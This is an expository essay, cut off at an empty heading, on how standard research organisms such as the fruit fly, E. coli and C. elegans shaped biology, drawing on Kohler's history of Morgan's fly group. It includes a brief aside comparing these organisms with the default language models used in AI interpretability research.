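# Standardized model organisms in biology and how they narrowed and enabled research

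## What a standard research organism is

Biologists usually want to know about living things in general, or about humans, but an experiment needs a particular organism, preferably one that survives and breeds in a laboratory. During the twentieth century, much of laboratory biology settled on a few species, among them the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* and the house mouse. Alfred and Baldwin (2015) point out in *New opportunities at the wild frontier* that work on the fly and *E. coli* alone produced landmark discoveries about heredity, the genetic code and the copying of DNA. Biologists, historians and philosophers have long argued about which questions the choice of a few species opened to study and which it closed off.

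An experimental organism is any species that scientists study in the laboratory, often to answer one particular kind of question. A model organism is a species that an organized community studies intensively as a stand-in for many other species and many biological processes. The philosophers of science Ankeny and Leonelli made this distinction in *What's so special about model organisms?* (2011), using pigeons as an example. Many scientists have worked on pigeons, but no "pigeon people" gather every year to exchange data, as the "worm people" who study *C. elegans* do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) uses the term more loosely, for any organism that scientists use as a model of something else, and treats the community and its resources as a matter of degree.

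A strain is a line of organisms within a species that laboratories maintain and breed separately. Standardization means making research subjects and working conditions uniform, so that different laboratories get comparable results. Breeders select animals until they vary as little as possible from one generation to the next, and laboratories also standardize conditions such as cages, food and lighting. Biologists often call the resulting standard strain the "wild type", although Ankeny and Leonelli describe it as produced by laboratory techniques such as cross-breeding and genetic manipulation.

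How much uniformity a study needs depends on its question. Physiologists who used frogs to study breathing looked for frogs of similar size and build, so they could treat many pairs of lungs as if they came from one animal. Standardized pigeons would be of little use to a researcher studying how pigeons differ in behaviour.

### Why findings might carry over

Biologists expect studies of flies to reveal something about humans because all living species share ancestors, and so share some of their genes and some of the ways their bodies develop. They call a gene or process conserved when different species have inherited it from a common ancestor and kept it in recognizable form. One example is programmed cell death, the regulated process by which an organism disposes of its own cells. Researchers identified key genes that control it in *C. elegans*, and later found corresponding genes in humans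 and the basic features of the process in both animals and plants.

Common descent makes such results likely for some processes but does not guarantee them for any, because species that share an ancestor have had separate histories since. In *Model Organisms* (2020), Ankeny and Leonelli stress that claims to generality need evidence case by case, and that this evidence mostly did not exist in the early years because nobody had yet sequenced the genomes needed to check. Researchers relied on assumptions, including that simpler organisms carry compact versions of the larger genomes of complex ones. That assumption has become harder to maintain, since the amount of DNA in a species is a poor guide to its complexity. Fly and worm genes also often differ considerably in sequence from their mammalian counterparts.

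Laboratories favor species with small genomes, fast reproduction and tolerance of inbreeding, and Nery, Daros and colleagues (2026) argue in *From few to many* that these same traits make the chosen species exceptions among living things. The way these species live in the wild also suggests that they are unusual. Flies and *C. elegans* colonize rotting food, breed quickly while it lasts and move on. Alfred and Baldwin call such species "ecological escape artists" because they tend to avoid the predators, competitors and harsh conditions to which slower-growing species have had to adapt. Their short generations are useful to geneticists, but this way of life leaves ecologists much less to study.

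Ankeny and Leonelli coined terms for two things that anyone claiming a finding carries over to other organisms has to specify. Representational scope is how wide a group of organisms researchers take the finding to apply to, and representational target is the phenomena they use an organism to study. When physiologists used the frog to find out how mammals breathe, respiration was the target and mammals were the scope. Scope can be narrow, as when biologists study shell growth in one species of terrapin to learn about turtles, or very wide, as when geneticists apply results from the fly to animals in general, including humans. The range of targets also varies between organisms. Dogs are valuable for research on behaviour and disease, but their large genomes and long generations make them awkward for genetics. Researchers use *C. elegans* for genetics, development, physiology and more.

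It helps to distinguish scope from target because an organism that works well for one target may not work for another. *C. elegans* has been an excellent guide to cell death in humans, but it can't be used to study how bones grow because it has none. According to Ankeny and Leonelli, model organisms are distinctive because researchers credit them with both wide scope and a wide range of targets.

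### One animal for each problem, or many problems for one animal

An older and quite different piece of advice is to choose an animal that suits the problem. In *The Progress of Physiology*, an address to an international congress in Boston in August 1929, the Danish physiologist August Krogh said that many problems have an "animal of choice", meaning one species, or a handful, in which the problem is easiest to study (Krogh 1929). In his example, his teacher Christian Bohr wanted to measure gas exchange in each lung separately, and found a tortoise whose windpipe divides unusually high in the neck, which made each lung accessible by itself.

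Biologists now call this Krogh's principle, and its best-known successes resemble the tortoise case. The squid *Loligo* has a giant nerve fibre, large enough for physiologists to control the voltage across its membrane, and their measurements supported the standard mathematical model of the nerve impulse. Hans Krebs worked out the cycle of reactions by which cells extract energy from food partly because pigeon breast muscle survives mincing well. Researchers chose each animal for an unusual feature that exposed a mechanism, not because it was typical, and had to find out afterwards whether the mechanism existed elsewhere.

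Krogh used the principle to argue for studying many species, though people often quote it to justify picking one convenient species and generalizing from it. He was asking for university chairs in comparative physiology, and told his audience that a general science of living matter would have to study the vital functions "throughout the myriads of organisms". He expected physiologists to understand the mammalian kidney before long, but thought they could solve the general problem of excretion only by studying excretory organs wherever they occur. Green, Dietrich and colleagues (2018), in *‘Extreme’ organisms and the problem of generalization*, therefore read the principle as a rule of thumb for getting access to a mechanism, which works properly only when comparison with other species follows. On their reading, researchers who use an organism chosen this way leave open how widely their findings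 apply, while those who use a model organism expect them to apply widely from the start.

The dominant practice in genetics came to be studying many problems in one animal. Laboratories can then reuse mutants, genetic maps and breeding protocols that others made for different purposes, and knowledge of the animal's development helps researchers interpret its behaviour or diseases. *Developmental genetics with model organisms* (2022) argues that genetics allows systematic analysis of many features within a single organism, and that processes understood in detail there can serve as models for others. The animal only has to be good enough for most problems, because the accumulated tools compensate when another animal would be better suited to a particular one.

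The guinea pig shows how the second approach could displace an animal that suited the first. Experimenters had used it since the seventeenth century. Unlike pigeons, guinea pigs develop something like scurvy on certain diets, and research on them contributed to the discovery of vitamin C and to a diphtheria vaccine. But they have long pregnancies and relatively few young. As genetics became more prominent, mice and rats had largely replaced them by the middle of the twentieth century, even though guinea pigs were still just as suitable for research on scurvy.

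### The label and the official list

Biologists used standard organisms long before they commonly called them "model organisms". Ankeny and Leonelli searched the scientific literature and found that the term was still not in common use in the late 1980s. It spread in the 1990s with the Human Genome Project, an international effort to sequence the DNA of humans and a few other species. A 1990 US government report on the project featured five other species: *E. coli*, budding yeast, *C. elegans*, the fruit fly and the mouse.

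The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, then gave the term official standing. In February 1999 it brought together about 80 scientists to discuss which non-mammalian species deserved shared genetic resources. In their summary, the meeting's chairs, Kucherlapati and Valle (1999), named five "major" organisms: budding yeast, *C. elegans*, the fruit fly, the zebrafish and the clawed frog *Xenopus*. They were chosen for their position in the tree of life, experimental history, number of investigators, and past contribution to biomedical knowledge. The last three criteria favored species that biologists had already studied heavily. The chairs admitted that so few organisms came nowhere near covering the diversity of the millions of animal species.

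Accounts differ on when a formal list appeared. Farris (2020), in *The rise to dominance of genetic model organisms and the decline*, of curiosity-driven research, dates it to 1999 and counts seven animals; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 2000 and eight organisms, rising to thirteen by 2007. The finished list is not in doubt. In January 2009 the web page NIH's *Model Organisms for Biomedical Research* named these thirteen:

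- two mammals, the mouse and the rat
- four other vertebrates and invertebrates long familiar in laboratories: the zebrafish, *Xenopus*, the fruit fly and *C. elegans*
- the chicken and the water flea *Daphnia*
- three fungi (budding yeast, fission yeast and the mould *Neurospora*) and the social amoeba *Dictyostelium*
- one plant, the thale cress *Arabidopsis thaliana*

The list fits the philosophers' definition only roughly. It omits *E. coli*, although few organisms have done more for molecular biology, and includes *Xenopus*, whose generation time Ankeny and Leonelli put at nearly three years. A generation that long practically rules out the kind of genetic analysis they consider typical of a model organism. The list is better read as a record of which research communities a medical funder had decided to support. That support gave researchers who competed for grants a reason to present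 their species as a model organism, and by 2010 laboratory manuals were describing "emerging" model organisms that included the honeybee, the yam and the wallaby.

### How a choice of organism closes off a question

Critics who say that standard organisms narrowed biology have at least three different things in mind, and each calls for a different remedy.

A standard organism sometimes lacks the feature a researcher wants to study. The roots of most land plants form a partnership with mycorrhizal fungi that matters a great deal to agriculture, but *Arabidopsis*, the standard laboratory plant, does not form it. Work on *Arabidopsis* might show how a plant manages without these fungi, but researchers need another species to study the partnership itself.

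Standardization can also remove variation found in the species. Wild zebrafish are genetically very diverse, and Alfred and Baldwin report that laboratory strains contain only a fraction of that diversity. If a researcher wants to know how much individual fish differ in their response to a drug, a uniform strain will give a clear answer that may hold for only a small part of the species. Using more strains or wild fish would solve this problem without switching to another species.

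Other organisms are still suitable for research, but attention has gone elsewhere. Squid are as good for studying nerves as they were in Krogh's day, but a young scientist may find that the tools, grants and jobs are all for work on mice. Farris found a similar shift in US research on brains and behaviour, towards four species whose genes researchers can readily alter. The shift appeared in published papers before it appeared in National Science Foundation grants, which suggests that researchers and journals started it and funders reinforced it. More money for neglected species might reverse such a shift, though probably not quickly if researchers' habits were the original cause.

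All three are claims about research that did not happen, or that would have turned out differently. Establishing them requires comparing the record of work on the standard organism with what researchers would otherwise have studied, and a suitable comparison is often hard to find.

*Arabidopsis* lacks the fungal partnership, but that alone does not show that the plant's popularity held back knowledge of the partnership. A critic would also have to show that botanists who chose *Arabidopsis* would otherwise have worked on plants that have the partnership. If other botanists were studying those plants all along, the loss to botany may have been small. The effect of missing variation is easier to test, because researchers can run the same experiment on several strains, or on wild animals, and see whether the result changes.

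Attention is harder to judge, because a rise in the number of papers on flies could reflect only the growth of neuroscience. Farris therefore compared papers on the fruit fly with papers on all other insects, and papers on the zebrafish with papers on all other fish. This is much better than counting fly papers alone, but it is still an incomplete measure. A group of species can lose share while the number of papers on it rises, and some people who work on flies might never have studied crickets instead.

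The alternatives to model organisms also changed over time. Cheap DNA sequencing arrived in the mid-2000s and let biologists study the genomes of far more species. Nery and colleagues report that it showed whole-genome duplication to be common in the history of fishes and crop plants, though it is rare among model organisms apart from *Arabidopsis*. Biologists could not easily have found this earlier by choosing other species, because before cheap sequencing even basic genetic tools for a new species took money and expertise that few laboratories had. A geneticist who gave up the fly in 1985 might have made much slower progress on one of a handful of other species, and the choice of the fly should be judged against that alternative.

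Interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal workings, has also concentrated on a few subjects, usually GPT-2 small, a single language model, and Pythia, a set of language models, all freely available. In AI safety, "model organism" generally means a language model that researchers have deliberately trained to show an unwanted behaviour, such as deception, so that they can study it. GPT-2 small and Pythia are not model organisms in that sense, and resemble the fly and the mouse only in being researchers' default subjects.

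## The fruit fly: evidence from the archives

The fruit fly was among the first animals that biologists remade as a standard research subject, and the historian Robert Kohler wrote the best-known account of how they did it. *Lords of the Fly* (Kohler, 1994) follows the American zoologist Thomas Hunt Morgan and his students from 1910 to 1940, first at Columbia University and then at Caltech. *Moral Economy, Material Culture, and Community in Drosophila Genetics* (Kohler, 1999) condenses the book's argument. Some of his best evidence comes from letters in which the geneticists complained, boasted and asked each other for flies before anyone knew how the work would turn out.

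### An animal for students

Biology students usually learn that Morgan chose the fruit fly because its practical advantages made it better than mice or peas for Mendelian genetics, the study of the regular ratios in which offspring inherit traits. *Developmental genetics with model organisms* says he started with flies because they were easy to breed in milk bottles with bananas as food, and produced a new generation every 10 to 14 days. Macmillan's *The Fruit Fly Drosophila melanogaster*, from a genetics textbook, adds that a female lays 400 to 500 eggs in ten days and that several hundred flies fit in a half-pint bottle.

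Kohler accepts that the advantages were real but denies that they were Morgan's reason for choosing the fly. Morgan had little reason to look for a good Mendelian animal, because for years he did not believe in Mendelian genetics. According to *The Drosophila Group*, he refused to accept it after 1900 and opposed the theory that chromosomes carry heredity when colleagues proposed it in 1902 and 1903.

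Laboratories seem to have taken up the fly mainly because it was good for student projects. It was plentiful in gardens and orchards in autumn, when courses began, and stayed active through the winter. Beginners often killed their cultures, but flies cost almost nothing to replace, whereas rodents were expensive and plants were seasonal. The same qualities gave the fly a low standing as a research animal.

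Accounts differ on who introduced Morgan to the fruit fly. Markow (2015), in *The secret lives of Drosophila flies*, traces the first laboratory flies to Charles Woodworth, an entomologist at Harvard who recommended them to his colleague William Castle. Markow writes that Morgan got his flies from Frank Lutz, an entomologist at the American Museum of Natural History. Carlson, in *Life Lines*, writes that Castle suggested the fly to Morgan directly. Either way, several biologists had used the fly before it became important to any of them.

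Morgan at first used the fly much as other researchers did. In 1907 he and a student, Fernandus Payne, tried to cause mutations by exposing flies to heat, cold and X-rays and by spinning them in a centrifuge, and Morgan also tried radium, acids, salts and alcohol. His students raised generations of flies in the dark, hoping that they would become eyeless like cave animals, but none of these experiments produced useful results.

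Cheapness and fast breeding did matter, as the textbooks say, because they explain why the laboratory had flies at all. But the textbooks are wrong that Morgan foresaw what the fly would be good for.

### The mutants of 1910

The experiment that changed the fly's status was about evolution. The Dutch botanist Hugo de Vries had proposed that species sometimes enter a "mutating period", in which they vary far beyond their usual range. Morgan wanted to find out whether intense selection could push a wild animal into such a period.

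Morgan was using flies to test de Vries's theory, which owed much of its support to the peculiarities of one plant. As Burian (1993) recounts in *How the Choice of Experimental Organism Matters*, de Vries had the bad luck to draw his evidence from *Oenothera*, the evening primrose. Its chromosomes join in rings and carry balanced lethal mutations, so its offspring depart from normal Mendelian patterns. Biologists discovered this only later, through painstaking work with the microscope.

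Morgan selected flies for about two years without success, and in January 1910 he complained bitterly about it to a colleague. Between then and May, mutants began to appear. The most striking was a male with white eyes instead of the normal red.

*What colour are your eyes?*, a lecture on the genetics of vision, describes the crosses that followed. Morgan mated the white-eyed male with red-eyed females, and all the offspring had red eyes. He then mated these offspring with each other and got about three red-eyed flies for every white-eyed one, the ratio Mendel had found for recessive traits in peas. But every white-eyed fly in this generation was male. This would happen if the gene for eye colour were on the X chromosome. A female has two X chromosomes, so a normal gene on one can mask a white-eye gene on the other, while a male has only one. After this result, Morgan had to accept that particular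 genes are located on particular chromosomes. When he found about a dozen more usable mutants over the following months, he dropped his other projects and devoted the laboratory to flies.

### Why they appeared there and then

Biologists had kept flies for about a decade by 1910, so it is odd that mutants suddenly appeared in one laboratory in one spring. Kohler attributes this to the number of flies. Visible mutations arise in any population at a low rate, which he puts at a few per hundred thousand. Suppose the rate is 3 in 100,000. The chance of seeing at least one new mutant among *n* flies is then 1 − 0.99997<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 1.5% for 500 flies and 95% for 100,000.

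Morgan's experiments with chemicals involved hundreds of flies at most, and his students' experiments in the dark were probably also too small. His search for a mutating period was much larger, and some of the Mendelian crosses he made next required him to examine more than 100,000 flies.

A later estimate supports the rate Kohler assumes. Komel (2023), in *Technology in scientific practice*, cites Hermann Muller, who joined Morgan's group as a student, as estimating that fly geneticists found barely 400 mutants among roughly 20 million flies between 1910 and 1926. At that rate, 2 per 100,000, Morgan would have had about a 1% chance of finding at least one mutant among 500 flies and an 86% chance among 100,000.

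The number of flies Morgan bred explains his first mutant better than the dozen that followed. At a rate of 3 new mutations per 100,000 flies, a dozen would take about 400,000 flies. Morgan may have bred that many, but Kohler also argues that he had become better at spotting mutants. Once he had seen a few unmistakable ones, he started to recognize others that he would previously have dismissed as extreme cases of normal variation. Some may not have been new mutations. Wild flies carry many hidden mutations, which show only when a fly inherits the same one from both parents, and inbreeding in bottles makes that more likely.

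Castle's work at Harvard is a useful check, because his experiments were probably large enough to produce mutants too. He mainly worked on rodents, and bred flies to answer critics who might say that inbreeding had weakened his animals' fertility. He only needed to know how many offspring his inbred flies produced, so he saved time by counting pupae, the immobile stage between larva and adult. Morgan's famous mutants were recognizable by their adult eyes, wings and bristles, and Castle did not inspect large numbers of adults. He must have looked at some, since Carlson reports that he and his students searched the wing veins for subtle variations. But at these rates, a few hundred or a few thousand adults would probably have included no such mutants.

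The comparison suggests that the discovery required both very large numbers of flies and someone examining the adults. Burian also concludes from the episode that an animal's other uses can keep it in a laboratory long enough for an unexpected one to appear. If the fly had been useless for teaching, Morgan might not have had it available.

### How mapping worked

Morgan first grouped the mutants by the part of the body they affected, such as eyes or bristles, and gave each one a formula that listed the hereditary factors it had or lacked. Every new mutant could force him and his students to revise all the other formulas. On 5 May 1912 two of the students, the undergraduates Alfred Sturtevant and Calvin Bridges, began arranging the mutants by their position on the chromosomes instead.

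Genes on the same chromosome tend to pass to offspring together. They sometimes separate because the two chromosomes of a pair can exchange matching segments while a female fly is forming her eggs, a process called crossing over. The further apart two genes are, the more likely an exchange is to occur between them, so geneticists can use how often genes separate to measure the distance between them.

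Suppose a female fly has the mutant versions of two genes on one chromosome and the normal versions on its partner. Most of her offspring will inherit both mutant versions or neither. If 10 out of 1,000 inherit only one, geneticists call those 10 recombinants. The recombination frequency is 10/1,000, or 1%, so the genes are 1 map unit apart.

Another thousand flies might easily yield 6 recombinants or 15. The standard error of the estimate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the frequency of recombinants and *n* the number of offspring. With *p* at 1%, the margin within which chance would keep the estimate about 95% of the time shrinks as follows:

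| Offspring counted | Recombinants expected | Margin of error, in map units |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | about 0.6 either way |
| 10,000 | 100 | about 0.2 either way |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | about 0.06 either way |

Counting a hundred times as many flies makes an estimate of the distance between two genes ten times as precise. If two genes are 1.0 and 1.2 map units from a third, crosses with 1,000 offspring each can't reliably show which is closer, but crosses with 100,000 usually can.

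Precision mattered because many biologists distrusted gene mapping. Nobody could see a gene, and to sceptics genes resembled the hypothetical particles of heredity that some nineteenth-century theorists had proposed and others had discredited. The group's best reply was to measure exact, repeatable distances between genes, which gave it a strong motive to run very large experiments. But these experiments turned up new mutants, and placing each one on the map required more crosses. Kohler compares the process to a breeder reactor, a nuclear reactor that makes more fuel than it uses.

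Each mutant also helped the group map later ones. When a fly with narrow, bar-shaped eyes appeared in 1913, the group first mated it with normal flies, which showed that the trait was dominant and its gene was on the X chromosome. They then crossed it with two X-chromosome mutants they already understood, calculated the gene's position from the recombinants, and kept the stock as a marker for later experiments. Komel reports that Columbia maintained over a hundred strains in 1914 and more than three times as many ten years later.

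The letters that Kohler quotes complicate his comparison a little. Morgan wrote of a "deluge" of flies in March 1911 and described himself as "head over ears in my flies" on 1 January 1912, but both letters predate the mapping project. The deluge must have started with his earlier Mendelian crosses. The map probably made it larger and certainly gave the group a use for it, since new mutants that made a formula harder to defend made a map more useful.

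### Rebuilding the fly

Wild flies were poorly suited to this work. Their chromosomes carried modifier genes, which alter the effects of other genes, and hidden lethal mutations, which kill flies that have no normal copy of the gene. A lethal mutation on one of a mother's two X chromosomes kills the half of her sons who inherit it, so she has two daughters for every son. A geneticist who did not know about the mutation would get the wrong ratio for any trait whose gene was nearby. Results also varied with food, temperature, moisture and where the flies were caught. If other laboratories could not reproduce Columbia's numbers, sceptics could conclude that the method worked only at Columbia.

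Sturtevant, Bridges and Muller first applied correction factors to their results, which satisfied no one. They then removed much of the variation by using one kind of food, one kind of bottle and one procedure for crosses. The rest was in the flies, and Bridges spent about a decade breeding it out. He could not edit a chromosome directly, so he used crossing over and selection to combine pieces from many stocks until he had chromosomes with useful markers and without the genes that distorted the ratios.

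Kohler concludes that the aims of Mendelian genetics were built into the fly. The group chose flies that gave Mendelian results and then used them to support Mendelian genetics, which risked circular reasoning. In 1918, for example, Muller dismissed data that did not fit his expectations, saying that inexperienced students had done the work. But the reasoning was not fully circular, because the modifiers and lethals that Bridges removed were themselves genes with positions on chromosomes, and geneticists could study them by the same methods. Cleaning the stocks made the rules easier to see and also made heredity look tidier than it is in wild flies.

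Muller's later work on X-rays shows both what the rebuilt fly made possible and how it could narrow a question. Visible mutations are so rare that even thousands of irradiated flies might yield only a few more than untreated ones, and observers could disagree about which flies to count. In 1926, Muller therefore looked for lethal mutations. He mated irradiated males with females whose X chromosomes carried visible markers, then bred from the daughters. Each daughter had one irradiated X and one marked X, and passed one or the other to each of her sons. If radiation had produced a lethal mutation on the irradiated X, all the sons who inherited it died, leaving only sons with the markers, and the absence of a whole class of flies was hard to overlook. The work won Muller a Nobel Prize in 1946.

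Komel argues that the stocks also shaped what Muller looked for. Members of the group had come to see each stock as embodying one or more altered genes, and used names such as "white-eye" for both the gene and the flies. Muller therefore described the effect of X-rays as changes in individual genes, although radiation might also have rearranged whole chromosomes or altered the rate of crossing over. Other geneticists adopted X-ray machines as a convenient source of mutants while some still disputed his interpretation. The fly made changes in individual genes much easier to find, though geneticists could still study the other effects.

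### Why a local method became universal

Morgan's group sent mutant stocks free to anyone qualified who asked, including new ones that his students had not finished studying. Bridges spent much of his time posting tubes of flies with instructions. In Kohler's view, this custom did more than publication to make the fly standard. Sceptics who received the stocks could confirm for themselves that mapping worked, rather than rely on a published report.

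Kohler calls a laboratory's unwritten rules its moral economy. He took the phrase from the historian E. P. Thompson, who used it for the shared sense of fairness behind food riots in eighteenth-century England. The rules concern who may use the tools, who gets credit and who decides what to work on. At Columbia everyone shared the stocks, and research topics came out of conversation in one crowded room. Credit went to the person who first made an idea work in an experiment, even if someone else had suggested it. The rule suited Bridges and Sturtevant, who produced results steadily. Muller, who was quick with ideas and slow to finish experiments, came to believe that Morgan had invented it to deny him credit he deserved.

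The rules for strangers were slightly stricter. Anyone who received flies had to be willing to send some in return and to tell the donor what experiments they were for. Nobody owned an ordinary stock, but it was polite to ask before using one that a colleague had taken years to build. When the Swedish geneticist Gert Bonnier did not ask Bridges, the others wondered whether they could trust him with more stocks. No one could reserve a research problem for long, either. Curt Stern once asked the group to leave him a question that both he and they had begun to study, and Sturtevant replied sharply that no one had copyright on any problem.

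Morgan attributed the generosity to abundance: "Drosophila is like the air we breathe—there is enough for all." Kohler largely agrees. When there are more problems than people to work on them, researchers gain little by hoarding, and each new user may discover something useful to the donor. He finds some support in other fields. Biologists who worked with maize, bacteria and bacterial viruses set up similar exchanges. Researchers were secretive in the search for new vitamins, where only the first to succeed gets the reward. One of Morgan's associates tried vitamin research and was disgusted by the secrecy.

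This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only a handful of cases, and Kohler doesn't claim that abundance was the only cause. American biologists already prized mutual aid, especially at the Marine Biological Laboratory at Woods Hole, where Morgan's whole group moved every summer with its flies. The group also had no rival of comparable size and talent for almost twenty-five years, so it risked little by helping others. The custom has lasted, and Dearden (2025), in *Why just fly?*, still counts the sharing of flies and results among the main reasons for the field's success.

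### The "bad bargain"

Other experimenters at the time connected heredity with how embryos develop or how species evolve, but mapping separated it from both. A map could locate the white-eye gene precisely, but it couldn't explain how the gene affects eye pigment or show whether white-eyed flies matter in nature. Morgan himself doubted that such extreme mutants had any role in evolution. Many biologists thought the fly group had made a bad bargain, in Kohler's phrase, by giving up relevance to embryology and evolution in return for plentiful data on chromosomes.

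Critics who studied evolution had a further complaint, because natural selection acts on the variation that Bridges removed. The laboratory also changed flies' living conditions. Markow points out that laboratory flies meet no predators or parasites, carry far fewer kinds of microbes and tend to be smaller than wild ones. In laboratory experiments, females that mate usually die earlier than virgins, but the opposite seems to be true in the wild. Large males nearly always have an advantage when experimenters put them in a small chamber with smaller rivals, but the advantage is less apparent on a piece of rotting fruit. These contrasts are tentative because few people have studied the species in the wild, but someone who knew only the standard fly would probably have been wrong about how mating affects a female's lifespan.

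People who had worked with Morgan and then switched to other organisms were largely responsible for reviving both questions in the 1930s and 1940s. According to the summary of Kohler's National Science Foundation grant, George Beadle developed a new way of doing developmental genetics, and Theodosius Dobzhansky developed a new way of doing evolutionary genetics.

In the mid-1930s Beadle and the embryologist Boris Ephrussi transplanted the rudiments of eyes from one fruit fly larva to another, and found that some eye-colour mutants lacked substances that normal tissue could supply. Identifying these substances was slow. In 1941 Beadle and the biochemist Edward Tatum switched to the bread mould *Neurospora crassa*, which makes nearly all its own vitamins and amino acids, and worked in the opposite direction, from known nutrients to mutants. They X-rayed the mould and looked for strains that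 would grow only when given a particular nutrient. Each strain had lost one step in a chemical pathway, which was evidence that genes control the enzymes that carry out these steps.

The mould was a better subject than the fly because its needs were chemically simple, but Beadle and Tatum owed their method of making mutants to Muller's flies. They also changed the question, discovering a good deal about how genes act in a cell but very little about how an egg becomes an animal. Geneticists later studied that development to great effect in the fly.

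Dobzhansky stayed within the genus and moved to *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, which he could collect in the wild in western North America. He compared the order of segments along its chromosomes. Sometimes a segment breaks out and is reinserted backwards, which geneticists call an inversion. Suppose one population has the order ABCDEF, another has AEDCBF and a third has AEBCDF. The second differs from the first by one inversion (of BCDE), and the third differs from the second by another (of DCB), but no single inversion turns the first into the third, so the second is probably the link between them. With enough samples, Dobzhansky could work out a family tree of wild populations.

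Kohler attributes the rapid growth of this project mainly to working practices, and argues that conflict within the fly group helped by isolating Dobzhansky from its usual methods. *Review of "Lords of the Fly" by Robert E. Kohler* (2008), an unsigned online review, objects that on Kohler's own evidence the theoretical discovery was at least as important, since nobody could have inferred ancestry from chromosomes without first understanding what inversions reveal. The objection seems fair, because the discovery gave Dobzhansky a reason to want the additional data that efficient collecting and breeding provided.

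Questions about development and evolution were largely missing from fly genetics for twenty years or more, but embryologists and naturalists went on studying them in other animals. When geneticists returned to these questions, they used induced mutations and the knowledge of chromosomes that mapping had supplied. A geneticist in 1912 would have had few means of explaining development along with inheritance. The critics were right about what mapping left out, but Beadle's and Dobzhansky's careers suggest that mapping postponed these questions more than it closed them off.

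Mapping did not immediately make *D. melanogaster* a model for other species either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fly researchers began to treat it as one only when molecular biology arrived in the 1950s, and until then they regularly compared it with closely related species.

### The organisms that failed

Kohler mentions several candidates that failed to become standard organisms. The British biologist Julian Huxley hoped that *Gammarus*, a small crustacean, would become a "British drosophila". Morgan's American opponents hoped that planarian flatworms would replace the fly. Others tried grasshoppers and fungus gnats.

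These cases matter because a history of one success makes it hard to tell which conditions caused the success and which merely accompanied it. The fly group had a fast-breeding animal, abundant mutants, a quantitative method, steady money and generous habits. If the people who worked on *Gammarus* had most of these advantages and still failed, some of them mattered less than they appear to. Burian complained in 1993 that historians and scientists prefer to study choices of organism that worked, though he cited a study of planarians as a valuable exception. He suspected that there were a huge number of unlucky choices. Mendel made one when, after finding his laws in peas, he tried to confirm them in hawkweed, which did not follow them.

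Historians have also written about Morgan more often than about other geneticists. Ankeny and Leonelli (2019), in *Organisms in experimental research*, note that Jonathan Harwood criticized this focus as early as 1987. They describe the scholarship on research organisms as almost exclusively qualitative and mostly about genetics and molecular biology.

### What one case can establish

Kohler gives reasons to doubt that one can generalize from the fly group. It was in effect a privately funded research institute inside a university zoology department. A Carnegie Institution grant kept Morgan and his former students together for about thirty years, and they remained a boss and his "boys" throughout. Most academic biologists of the time avoided competition by working on different organisms. He argues that the case is still instructive because every laboratory has to settle who gets tools, credit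 and authority, even if each does so differently.

That defence works better for some of Kohler's claims than for others. One well-documented case is enough to refute the idea that scientists always choose a standard organism for the advantages that later make it famous. The dates of the experiments and Morgan's letters are good evidence of such a case, and further cases would not change the conclusion. Letters can also show how people understood their work at the time, which a count of publications cannot. But Kohler's claim that abundance produces generosity is about research communities in general, so testing it requires looking for other cases, such as an organism with plenty of mutants whose users hoarded them, or one with few mutants whose users shared them.

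In *Lords of the Fly Revisited*, Kohler (2022) returned to his book after almost thirty years. The *Journal of the History of Biology* published it in the same year as Karen Rader's reflections on *Making Mice*, her history of the laboratory mouse. Mice are a useful comparison for Kohler's argument about sharing, because he observes that suppliers of the standard mammals used in medical research tend to sell them. He suggests that a connection with a powerful profession changes the rules of exchange.

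## E. coli and C. elegans: two other ways to become standard

Morgan had fruit flies on hand for student projects before he found out what research they suited. *E. coli* came into genetics in much the same way, from teaching laboratories. *C. elegans* was chosen deliberately. In 1963 the molecular biologist Sydney Brenner decided which problem he wanted to solve, worked out what kind of animal he would need, and looked for one. If a deliberate choice protects a field against blind spots, research on the worm should have fewer of them than research on the bacterium.

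### Two strains from the shelf

The German paediatrician Theodor Escherich discovered *E. coli* in the 1880s while studying the gut microbes of infants. Blount (2015), in *The unexhausted potential of E. coli*, attributes its later popularity to how easy it is to find and keep. Almost everyone's gut contains harmless strains that grow fast on many nutrients, so teaching laboratories usually had some. In the early twentieth century, it was one of the most widely available bacteria for microbiologists to use in experiments.

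Most later *E. coli* research used descendants of two samples. One, K-12, came from the stool of a diphtheria patient in 1922. According to *O antigen biogenesis sensitises Escherichia coli K-12 to bile salts*, Stanford's bacteriology department kept it for teaching, and it did not appear in the scientific literature until 1944. The history of the other, strain B, is more obscure, but Daegelen, Studier and colleagues (2009), in *Tracing ancestors and relatives of Escherichia coli B*, traced it to Félix d'Herelle, who was using it in Paris by 1918 to study phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. It passed between laboratories for about twenty years before reaching the microbiologist Salvador Luria in the United States.

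Geneticists and biochemists mostly took up K-12, while phage researchers took up B. *Understanding the differences between genome sequences of Escherichia coli B strains* describes the two as closely related, so using both added less variety than it might seem.

Nobody kept systematic records of K-12's descendants. Barbara Bachmann, who set up a stock centre for them at Yale, had to reconstruct their family tree from old notebooks. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg's laboratory lost the culture it had received from Edward Tatum and replaced it with another sample from Stanford. Two stocks labelled "wild-type K-12" therefore have separate histories.

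### A lucky strain for genetics

In the early 1940s most biologists believed that bacteria reproduced only by dividing, which would mean that geneticists could not cross them. Lederberg and Tatum tested this in 1946. They mixed two mutants of K-12, each unable to make several nutrients that the other could make, and spread them on a medium without those nutrients. Neither mutant could grow there alone, but the mixture produced about one colony for every ten million cells.

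They used mutants with several defects to rule out the simpler explanation that the defects had reversed themselves. If one defect reverses itself in 1 cell out of 10<sup>7</sup>, two independent defects will both reverse in only about 1 cell out of 10<sup>14</sup>. That is far too rare to account for the colonies, so some of the cells must have exchanged genes.

The exchange depends on F, a ring of DNA that lets one cell pass genes to another through direct contact, and K-12 happened to carry it. Lederberg later surveyed other strains and found that only about one in twenty would cross with K-12, so a similar experiment on a strain picked at random would probably have failed. Tatum had been using K-12 to study how bacteria make an amino acid, which did not require a fertile strain.

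Changes in the laboratory may have made the strain even more useful. Browning, Hobman and Busby (2023), in *Laboratory strains of Escherichia coli K-12*, sequenced two of the oldest surviving stocks. In one but not the other, a stray piece of DNA had disrupted a gene that normally restrains F, so the cells were always ready to transfer it. It is unclear when the disruption occurred, so it may or may not have helped Lederberg and Tatum, but it certainly made gene transfer easier to study.

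### Seven viruses and one host

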